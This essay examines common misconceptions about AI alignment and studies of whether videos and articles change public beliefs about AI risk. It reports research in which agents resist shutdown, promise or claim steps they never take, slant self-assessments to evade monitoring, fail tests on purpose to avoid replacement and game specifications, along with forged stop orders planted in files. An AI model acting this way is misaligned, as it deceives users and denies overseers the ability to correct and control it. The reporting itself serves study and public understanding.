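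Asimov's second law requires robots to obey people, without specifying which people. A strict rule to stop on command would let anyone who could plant a sentence in a spreadsheet switch an AI agent off. Biyani and colleagues hid false orders to stop in files that agents had to read for their work, and removed the signature check that let the agents verify who was speaking. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 false orders, and Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none. But Qwen also ignored 47.5% of real requests on the same kind of task, compared with 4% for Gemini. With the signature check in place, Qwen failed to comply with only 11.7% of real requests, and the failure rate of another model, Fable 5, fell from 23% to zero. Part of the improvement came from giving the agents a way to verify who was speaking, which none of the laws in Asimov's stories provides.

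### "A program that predicts text can't be dangerous"

Some newcomers reason that a language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next and has no body, so the worst it can do is write something unpleasant. One of the AI experts in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put the point technically: "LLMs are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives."

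When newcomers say that a language model can't do harm because it only produces text, people often answer, correctly, that words can persuade or deceive. The better answer today is that developers connect the models to tools. The model still predicts text, but that text can include commands in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out these commands, which might delete a file or send a payment, and passes the results back to the model as more text.

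In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an administrator needed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, working as a research assistant, to stop for a security update. Its tools showed that stopping would mean permanent deletion and that nobody was likely to notice if it kept running. When the administrator left the decision to the model, it replied that it would keep running in the background. It never used the shutdown tool, whereas a model without tools could only have asked to keep running.

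This was a simulation in which another model played both the administrator and the computer system, so no real system stayed switched on. The agents that breached a separate company during an evaluation are a better example of harm outside a simulation. The belief was more reasonable when most models could only chat. A language model may still have no motives of its own, but that doesn't limit what an agent built from one can do.

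### "Alignment only means making chatbots polite"

One misconception is that alignment means making a chatbot polite and getting it to refuse some requests, which are the results of alignment work that most people see. This resembles a view held by some researchers, that a system is aligned when it reliably does what its users ask. The popular correction is that alignment covers the goals a system pursues, and that a polite system can still pursue the wrong goal.

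Recent evidence strongly supports this correction. In 35% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agent agreed to take the step its user needed but never took it. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. In both kinds of case, someone who read only the conversation would have thought the agent was helping.

Records of the agents' actions were not always enough either. When users asked agents to assess themselves or advise on whether to keep them, 65% of the cases of self-preservation involved covert behavior, such as a slanted recommendation. Automatic checks of the agents' tool use caught only about a quarter of these cases, because the agent had submitted the requested report and the problem was in its content.

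Polite behavior also complicates the scoring. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61% of runs, but in 43% of those runs it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as a delay because the person had already told the agent to decide. Many users would call it considerate, though, and an agent that asks before deleting itself may be doing what its owner would want.

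### How common are these beliefs?

The best evidence comes from AI researchers, many of whom are themselves new to alignment. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates said in a talk that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, and a fuller analysis of the transcripts gives 41%. More of them, 76%, had heard of AI safety.

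Gates presented two arguments to 97 people. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted the first argument and 55 accepted the second. Both counts are on the high side because they include people who also rejected the argument at another point.

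People who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that would lead it to resist shutdown, or that human or AI overseers would catch the problem. These are serious objections, and neither depends on believing that machines must be conscious. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, so the share of people who have heard of alignment is surely higher today.

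About five months later, Gates's project wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new in their work. None of the 13 who had shown some interest in moving into alignment research were among those 12. There was no comparison group, and people who had spent an hour being interviewed may have been reluctant to say it made no difference.

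Field tested several of the beliefs more directly in a survey that reached 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Of the respondents, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. But 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

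Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (Field's summary mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) 47% said they knew the alignment problem itself well or fairly well.

Respondents who knew more of the terms were less likely to think that they could always turn an AI off. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought so, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

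That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Safety researchers know these terms because of their jobs, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship programme as Field. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. About one in ten people replied, so the sample may also contain too many who already had strong opinions.

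Field then tested whether reading changed respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three warned about advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

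Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. A modest effect could easily go undetected in groups that small, so the result doesn't show that reading makes no difference. The texts also argued for concern in general, and none was written to answer a particular mistake, such as the belief that people can always turn an AI off.

Neither Gates nor Field sampled people who watch a stamp collector video and then search online for answers to their questions. These viewers' beliefs may be more mistaken than those of AI researchers, or just less settled.

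### Do corrections work?

Physics teachers have studied for decades how to correct the firm but mistaken ideas about motion that students bring to class. Many students believe, for example, that an object needs a constant push to keep moving at a constant speed. Derek Muller, who later founded the science channel Veritasium, tested whether a video should mention such mistakes.

Muller, Bewes and colleagues, in *Saying the wrong thing*, a study from 2008, assigned first-year physics students at the University of Sydney at random to one of four online videos about Newton's first two laws. They answered the same 26 questions before and after watching. All four videos contained the same correct physics:

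| Video | What it added to the correct physics |
|---|---|
| Exposition | Nothing |
| Extended exposition | Interesting facts that the test didn't cover |
| Refutation | A speaker who stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong |
| Dialogue | A student who held those misconceptions and a tutor who talked them through |

There were good reasons to expect the plain lecture to work best. People can take in only so much at once, and earlier research had found that extra material often distracts them. Viewers might also remember the mistake and miss the correction, because it's harder to glance back at an earlier point in a video than in a text.

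Instead, students learned most from the two videos that raised misconceptions. Average gains were 0.79 standard deviations higher with the refutation than with the plain lecture, and 0.83 higher with the dialogue. If the gains follow a bell curve, the average student who watched either video improved more than nearly four-fifths of those who watched the lecture. Students who knew the least benefited most, and those who already knew a lot were no worse off. The extended exposition was as long as the dialogue, so extra viewing time doesn't explain the dialogue's advantage.

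The experiment took place online, in the students' own time, which makes it closer to YouTube than most laboratory studies are. But the researchers analysed only 364 of the 678 students who took part. They removed those who failed to finish, skipped part of the video, watched more than one video or rushed the questions, as well as 30 who had scored above 95% on the first test. This excludes people like the YouTube viewers who leave halfway. The students also took the second test straight after the video, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered a month later.

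Muller and Sharma (2012), in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, drew on work with more than a thousand students over three years to explain why plain lectures work so poorly. Misconceptions make students wrongly think they already know the subject, so they put less effort into learning it. The old ideas also interfere with their memory of the new ones. Similarly, someone who is sure that alignment means politeness could watch a good video about goals, recognise the word "alignment" and still believe it means politeness.

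Similar results hold for written text. Prinz, Kollmer and colleagues (2022), in *Refuting student teachers' misconceptions about multimedia learning*, tested 96 student teachers with misconceptions about how people learn from words and pictures. Texts that stated and refuted those misconceptions worked, whereas standard texts did not. Adding concessions to what the student teachers already believed seemed to bring no further benefit, although there may be other reasons to admit what is right in a misconception, such as accuracy.

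A correction can also backfire. Muller and colleagues mention earlier research in which some students found support for their mistaken ideas in texts meant to refute them, either because the refutation wasn't direct enough or because the students lacked the reading skills to follow it. A video that spends four minutes on a lively robot villain and twenty seconds explaining that real systems needn't hate anyone would run the same risk.

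None of these experiments on correction was about alignment. In physics, people agree on the right answers and have reliable tests of whether students know them. But when Field asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people think AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly", and another that people think AI will eventually destroy humans. A teacher can check whether viewers understand why the tea robot presses its own button when shutdown is worth 15, but would find it much harder to grade their answers on whether people will be able to switch off AI systems in 2030.

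## Which misunderstandings have popular explanations spread?

Newcomers get some of their misconceptions from the explanations themselves. They may come to believe that an AI in a factory will turn the world into paperclips, that programmers type a goal into an AI, that AI systems crave reward, or that experts agree on what will happen in 2027. Each of these beliefs simplifies a more defensible idea, and some of the people who proposed the original ideas have spent years trying to correct the simplified versions.

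### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003) used it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first use illustrates that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be completely arbitrary, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, the AI's well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

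Yudkowsky wrote about paperclips in March of the same year, on a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He described hostile AIs with pure computing power and no other human qualities, devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He argued that this seems stupid to people only because they judge it with a full set of human morals. LessWrong's wiki has changed its account of the idea's origin. In the revision history shown in Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older version traces the idea to conversations between the two men in about 2003, and a newer one credits Yudkowsky with the first mention.

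In the version of the paperclip story most people know, someone asks the AI for paperclips, which doesn't happen in either text. Computer scientist Arun tells the popular version in his blog post *Let's make paperclips!*, where a capable AI is given the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible and pursues it with everything it can reach.

Yudkowsky complained about this version on Twitter in October 2022. He said people imagine that the first highly capable AI appears in a paperclip factory, mechanically follows its orders, and does what its owners intended but to excess. He called the lesson of that story false and not valuable. He had meant that if people hand the future to just any superintelligence, the world that best satisfies its goal may be one they would find nearly worthless, even if they were open-minded about strange forms of value. He repeated the complaint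 to a much larger audience in March 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*.

The two versions call for different remedies. If the danger is that AI obeys too literally, people should word their requests more carefully. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* explains why careful wording might not help. In its example, John asks Mary for ten paperclips, but she ignores him and starts making mountains of them. When he asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, she makes more paperclips. Researchers call it outer misalignment when John asks for the wrong thing, and inner misalignment when Mary doesn't care what he asked for. The agent that ran to the coin's old spot was an example of inner misalignment, since its reward was correct.

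Yudkowsky now says that inner misalignment was the original lesson. He may well have had something like it in mind, but it isn't quite stated in the texts from 2003. His message was about what is now called the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom, in his paper, blamed a mistake by the designers. Researchers only started using the terms "inner" and "outer" widely after a 2019 paper. The factory story is therefore a distortion, but the official correction also applies a later idea to the original example.

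The paperclip maximizer was not meant as a forecast. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, defines it as a machine that values each paperclip by the number of seconds it lasts and picks whichever action it expects to produce the largest total. A note below the definition explains that people who warn of a "paperclip maximiser" don't necessarily expect an AI to have a goal so easy for humans to understand. They expect it to have a goal that differs from what people want, and to pursue that goal so thoroughly that the result is as worthless as paperclips.

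When asked in a later discussion, even Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, guessed there was only about a one in four chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny repeated shapes of any kind, such as paperclips. He said he had never considered the question before and that his guess could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

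Reading the story as a prediction can also make people less worried than they should be. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that nobody will deliberately build a paperclip maximiser, so people who examine the story can rightly dismiss it and may then dismiss the risk too.

Even the factory version is partly right, because AI systems do game their specifications, as agents did in the 2026 tests by Phan and colleagues. But those agents cheated at a single task and stopped when it ended. The factory version also has the AI pursue its goal without limit, which these results don't show.

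### A goal written into the machine

The paperclip maximiser and the stamp collector's machine each have a clearly identifiable goal. In 2003 it was reasonable to expect that real AI would too. Bostrom even recommended designing it that way. If a superintelligence had "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and that goal was friendliness, it would protect that goal as it would any other.

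Developers build language models differently. A language model is a network of many billions of numbers, called weights, which turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the", and the network gives "mat" a probability of 10%. If the next word in the training text is "mat", the training software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability, perhaps to 10.1%. It repeats this across trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies, and on tasks where software or people score its attempts.

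After training, the weights contain no line that states a goal, so developers can't change the model's aims by editing one. They chose the text, the examples and the scoring, and they can test how the model behaves, but they can't simply look up what it will try to do in a new situation.

Some of the people best known for the older picture now stress this themselves. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses AI systems as "grown" and not "crafted". According to StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, Soares and Yudkowsky said on another podcast that making an AI was more like growing an organism than writing code. They don't find this reassuring, because developers can't read a grown system's goals the way a programmer can read a bad goal after writing it.

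The older picture is still useful in places. A chess program does search for the move that scores best under a rule somebody wrote. An AI agent also has a written goal of a kind, the one its user types into the prompt, and it will often plan and retry for hours to reach it. But training determines what the agent does with those words. When Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown to submit its work, nobody had written "finish the task before shutting down" into it. Someone who expects a single top goal would look for a hidden one to explain this, but there may not be one. The agent may just have a strong habit of finishing work, which gives way to other habits when the wording changes.

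One argument that training could still produce something like a paperclip maximiser starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression, which means replacing many particular facts with a few general patterns. If a system compresses its goals too, they should become simpler as it becomes more capable. The simplest goals may be to make as many copies as possible of some small thing, anywhere in the universe, because "more of this pattern" is easier to represent than rules about families or fairness. A human parallel is the philosopher who begins with many values, decides that pleasure explains them all, and ends up wanting to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

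Training would penalise a system for acting on such a goal, but the argument holds that a system that understood its situation might behave well until people trusted it. Its good behaviour would then no longer depend on its goals, and nothing would stop them from becoming even simpler. The researcher who set out this argument called the part about simple goals vague and speculative, and didn't claim to endorse the whole. The argument is better than the factory story because it starts from a trained system, but very few people who know the paperclip example have heard it.

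### Does a trained system want its reward?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. The word makes people think of giving a dog a biscuit, so they easily conclude that the system wants reward and that a clever enough system would seize control of whatever provides it.

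Stories about wishes encourage the idea that a network tries to satisfy its reward from the start of training. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), introduces the subject with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. A genie grants the wish, and his food and daughter turn to gold too. The story is a good warning about badly chosen rewards, but an untrained network, unlike the genie, doesn't set out to satisfy the wish as worded or to do anything else.

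In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that people were wrong to expect highly capable trained systems to seek reward for its own sake. He defined a "reward optimizer" by the choices it reliably makes. If it can either get the reward without eating pizza or eat pizza without getting the reward, it takes the reward.

Turner's case rests on how the training works. In the simplest version of the methods he had in mind, each update follows a rule:

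change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction

The learning rate is a small number that keeps each step short. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the system's last action more likely. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it puts in the bin, and could get 1,000 by tampering with the counter. If it never tampers during training, the 1,000 never enters the rule. Training only strengthens whatever led the robot to bin cans, which might be a preference for tidy floors or a habit of picking up shiny things, and the robot doesn't need to know that the reward exists.

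A robot that worked like the stamp collector's machine, with reward in place of stamps, would tamper with the counter on its first day.

Turner described reward as something that chisels habits of thought into a network, and suggested replacing the word with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest a treat. He added that a system with goals other than reward would have a reason to avoid pressing its reward button. A robot that cares about binning cans and understands its training can foresee that a large reward for tampering would make it care about tampering.

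Replies began at once, some from people with a lot of experience. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, agreed that trained systems probably aren't purely optimising anything. But he expected that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing whatever leads to reward would tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Training favours what scores well, so over time it should favour reward-seeking. For example, if the people scoring the cleaning robot sometimes give it credit for a can it has only hidden, a robot that aims for credit will outscore one that aims for a clean floor.

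Defenders of the essay replied that what a system learns first matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the early examples, the system could learn to pursue either or both. If it learns to pursue the task and later becomes capable enough to understand its training, it may act to preserve that goal. Critics answered that this requires the reward to match the task almost perfectly, which is rare.

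A researcher who helped write the 2019 paper on inner alignment said that it already contained Turner's basic point and that most serious alignment researchers understood it. Turner doubted that most did, because he kept reading arguments that seemed to assume the opposite.

Other critics thought the essay was spreading its own misunderstanding. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which covers methods like the update rule above but not systems that plan ahead by predicting reward. One critic still called the essay harmful, because readers came away with a much broader belief than the argument supported. This critic thought that both people and language models do optimise reward, and gave cheating by Anthropic's Claude models as an example. Another reader asked for a theorem or paper to back that up.

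By 2025 companies and users had seen AI models cheat so often that people were asking Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that the term "reward hacking" covers two different behaviors. An AI that overwrites its own reward function to always return the highest possible number is pursuing reward itself. An AI that hardcodes test answers instead of writing the function it was asked for is gaming the specification. Turner thought that nearly all the observed cases, including frequent corner-cutting by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were specification gaming. When Anthropic tried to nudge a model step by step into editing its own reward function, the model did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

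Some readers weren't convinced that the distinction is so clear. One thought that a supposed example of reward-seeking might equally count as gaming the instruction to "make this function return a low value", and concluded that the distinction "might not be very natural". Another suggested tracing the chain of causes from the task to the recorded score and asking which link the AI is trying to influence.

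Turner also came to agree with his critics on some points. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on a lot of text about AIs that want reward and may come to imitate them. He withdrew his argument that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was, since modern models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He also accepts that a model's written reasoning doesn't prove what its motive is. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating something from its training text, seeking reward as a step towards another goal, or actually wanting reward.

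In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some agents deliberately failed a short test when a high score would have led to their replacement. This also complicates the popular view, because an agent that cared only about its score would not have failed on purpose. However, a test score isn't the same as the reward used in training.

The popular account is right about the practical danger. A flawed reward can produce bad behaviour whether or not the system wants the reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common flaw, rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. A parent who praises a household robot for buying ingredients as well as for serving dinner may end up with a full larder and no dinner. The parent would need to change what they praise even if the robot has no feelings about praise.

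### A story taken for a consensus

"AI 2027" describes, month by month, one way the next few years could go. Its forecasters later added a note to prevent a misunderstanding. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. If a forecaster gave 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 would be the best single guess but would still probably be wrong. A scenario like this also includes hundreds of specific events, such as a theft or a committee vote, and nobody expects all of them to happen in order.

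A video based on such a scenario can easily lose these qualifications, because doubt slows a story down. In a comment on the AI in Context team's December 2025 retrospective, a critic listed caveats they thought the video should have emphasised. The scenario depends on its authors' guesses, so viewers who don't share or trust those guesses have little reason to accept the conclusions. Some critics of the authors' model say its headline dates come mostly from choices built into it, regardless of the data. The forecast also relies heavily on a graph by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. The critic cited several writers who thought the graph couldn't support predictions about future AI.

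The same critic objected that the video implied most experts agreed with the scenario. They cited a 2023 survey whose typical respondent expected human-level AI decades later, and a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that existing approaches would produce it. AI has advanced so much since then that the surveys are little evidence of who was right. But they do show that experts were divided when the video came out, so viewers who concluded that experts agreed were mistaken. Turing Award winners such as Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton openly rejected the views behind the scenario.

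Matt Reardon, another critic, complained mainly that the video didn't make an argument, and thought the "MechaHitler" video did better. YouTube commenters called "AI 2027" too speculative and alarmist, disliked how it set the United States against China, or said that language models are only prediction tools that could never reach superintelligence.

The team listed these complaints in its own retrospective. The lack of argument was partly a choice, because the team looks for "stories we can attach important technical points to, rather than pure explainers". It also counted "citing serious researchers" among the likely reasons for the video's success, so the citations that reassured viewers may also have given them the false impression of agreement. The team's most substantial response to the complaints was the third video, in which Floyd goes through an argument and says where he disagrees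 with his source.

The video also had defenders. About 97% of the people who rated it on YouTube clicked "like", and two people at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, said it was the one thing they would recommend to a friend. Their recommendations suggest that these specialists didn't think the video got the subject badly wrong, though neither the recommendations nor the likes show that it was balanced.

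Events since then have matched the scenario more closely than many critics expected. In it, AI speeds up research at the leading AI company during 2026 and disrupts the job market for junior programmers by the end of the year. In reality, by December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whatever faults METR's graph has, people who expected the trend to stall were wrong.

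Some details differ from the scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain is clearly ahead of its rivals. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the front. More importantly, the events that frighten viewers come later. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers some months afterwards. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the companies slow down and people keep control, and another in which AI kills nearly everyone by about 2030. The forecasters' success with 2026 is a good reason to take their view of the pace seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about the endings, which depend on what goals very capable systems turn out to have and whether people can correct them.

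A frightening video is alarmist if the danger is remote but accurate if it isn't, so the charge of alarmism is hard to assess without knowing how remote the danger is. The complaint about missing caveats applies in either case, because viewers could have used them.

### Can the corrections catch up?

Mistakes are easiest to fix before a video is published. AI in Context gets comments from colleagues and outside volunteers, and asks its technical advisers to approve each video before release. This review should catch a wrong date or a garbled description of training, but it is less likely to catch an assumption that the advisers share with the makers, such as one about how much a scenario proves.

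After publishing a video, a creator can edit the description, pin a comment or cut a passage, but can't replace the video with a corrected version at the same URL. Later viewers may read the pinned comment, but people who watched in the first week have no reason to come back for it.

A later video has a better chance of being watched, but probably by different people. The "AI 2027" video brought the channel about one subscriber for every 45 views, and most of the other viewers would see a follow-up only if YouTube recommended it. The channel's next long video drew far fewer views, so most of the first audience probably never saw it. Caveats therefore do more good in the original video, near the beginning, before many viewers have left.

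Written explanations are easier to change than videos, but people don't always revise them fully. By April 2023, the last edit date on GreaterWrong's copy of the wiki entry, LessWrong's editors had renamed the "paperclip maximizer" the "squiggle maximizer", after a tiny shape that means nothing to people, so that nobody would think of a factory. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* now has a historical note about the misreading near the top. Further down, the entry still says that a dependably safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly with human values" or with the ability to infer them, which again presents an AI's goal as something programmers write in.

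One reader objected to the new name, arguing that paperclips and squiggles had become different ideas despite their shared origin, and that the paperclip story was a good one to tell a beginner. When a commenter pasted the historical note under an introduction to alignment, its writer replied that the introduction acknowledged the original meaning later on, and that the familiar version was still useful for getting people to think about objectives.

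Yudkowsky's complaint on Twitter baffled some of the people who had learned the familiar version. One asked on LessWrong how the example could be wrong when Bostrom's book, Miles's stamp collector video and a popular introduction on the blog Wait But Why all used something like it. Another wondered why anyone would let a misreading of such an important idea spread for a decade and then correct it in an unclear tweet. A third suggested the field should have used many different examples from the start. A listener who misunderstands one example will probably misunderstand the next in a different way, and can work out the intended meaning from what the examples have in common.

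People can even lose track of their own arguments. As examples of AI models cheating piled up, Turner drafted a post admitting that some of the predictions about reward in his 2022 essay had failed. He then remembered that the essay hadn't been about that kind of cheating.

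## Do videos and articles change what the public believes about AI risk?

Researchers can't grade beliefs about AI risk as right or wrong, the way Muller graded physics tests, so they ask whether a video or article makes people think harm from AI is more likely or worry about it more. Many have used a pre-post design, in which the same people answer the same questions before and after watching the video or reading the article.

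### Does AI make the list?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity's survival, began running such studies in December 2022. Its founder, Otto Barten, wrote in *Paper Summary* (2023) that Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Each of ten groups of 50 saw one video or article. Three groups watched videos: a warning from Elon Musk, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears, and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie called "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E". The other seven read articles from American or Dutch news outlets.

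Before and after seeing a video or article, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century. Georgiadis counted someone as more aware if AI appeared only on their second list or ranked higher there than on the first. By this measure, 26% to 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the video or article, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

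The ranking question doesn't mention AI, so it can't suggest the idea to respondents. Barten has defended it by arguing that people who are asked for a percentage will give one, sometimes a high one, even if the risk had never occurred to them. But listing AI is weak evidence that someone considers the risk likely, since a person who writes "nuclear war, a pandemic, AI" may think all three have almost no chance of happening.

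The scoring also counts only increases. A reader of the summary objected that the study recorded a drop in someone's estimate as "no effect". Suppose a video changes nobody's mind, but 10 of its 50 viewers answer differently the second time by chance, five going up and five going down. Under this scoring, the video would count as having raised awareness in 10% of viewers. Barten replied that the paper also included average changes, which account for decreases, and the average did rise.

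Videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 points, but there were only three videos. The CNN report did especially well. One reader credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the six-minute clip is an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, while an article mainly about Hawking had unremarkable results.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new surveys, adding a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10:

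| Item | AI entered or rose on the list | Rise in average estimate | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky's article in Time | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Barten and Roman Yampolskiy's article in Time | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
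| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory attributed the differences in effect to trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with fewer than two-thirds for Fox News. That may be right, but the items also differed in argument and length, and the Fox video raised estimates about as much as The Economist did. With 50 people per item, the difference between 52% and 48% is two people. To its credit, the Observatory reported that an article by its own founder had one of the smallest effects on people's estimates.

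No one followed up with participants weeks later in either round. The first study used a rule of thumb from earlier research that about half of such effects last. Barten later cited an average lasting conversion rate of 22%, the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and didn't change back. He has also said that the Observatory's articles initially convert 34% to 50% of readers. Half of that is 17% to 25%, so the 22% figure probably depends on the same rule.

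From this rate he estimated that the Observatory's media work had converted about 1.8 million people. The estimate assumes roughly 8 million readers, a number based mostly on newspaper circulation, and he thought it might be too high. Circulation includes people who never open the article, whereas the people in the surveys had agreed to read it.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. One counterargument was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

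Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point jump in the median makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. If the middle respondent moves from 40–60% to 60–80%, the median rises 20 points. The average, calculated from the same midpoints, rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

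The people least familiar with the subject raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by three points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the group is too small to show that experts found the talk unconvincing. The groups began with similar estimates, so the experts had as much room to change theirs as everyone else.

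The researchers grouped people by prior knowledge but asked about it only after the event. Someone who had learned a lot that evening might then rate their earlier knowledge as low, and this alone could make the least informed group look the most likely to change their minds.

The least informed people also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with one side's best speaker, even with a questioner present, made newcomers overconfident.

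People who come out in the evening for a book with that title are unlikely to be representative of the public. Half the audience had put the risk at around 50% or more before Soares began, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5%, though the questions weren't identical and AI had advanced a great deal in between.

### What would a control group change?

Neither of these studies has a control group of people who answer the same questions but see something else, or nothing. Suppose 10% of a group name AI as a likely cause of extinction before watching a video about AI, and 48% do afterwards. Without a control group, a researcher would attribute the whole 38-point rise to the video. But suppose a control group watches a film about volcanoes and rises from 10% to 18%, because answering the question the first time made some of them think about it. The effect of the AI video is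 then 38 − 8 = 30 points.

People also guess what the researcher wants. Anyone who answers a question about extinction, watches a warning about AI and is then asked the question again can work out which answer that is. Showing a control group a film about volcanoes doesn't fully solve this, because those viewers will guess that the study is about volcanoes. The effect may be even stronger when researchers ask people how much their own views have changed. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants said that a three-minute article had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. They may have been right, but nobody had measured their concern beforehand.

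Survey participants also pay more attention than most viewers. Georgiadis paid people to finish one item, while the average viewer of the "AI 2027" video on YouTube watched 29% of it. The Harvard audience's interest could bias the result either way, because interested people listen carefully but may have already heard the arguments and so have less reason to change their minds.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The polls were an attempt to separate the effect of a particular argument from the effect of reading any argument. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

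The first poll listed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, even though many had called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, for an average rise of 1.3 points. A sample of 40 is tiny, but the contrast matters for videos because viewers who scroll down to the comments usually find counterarguments there.

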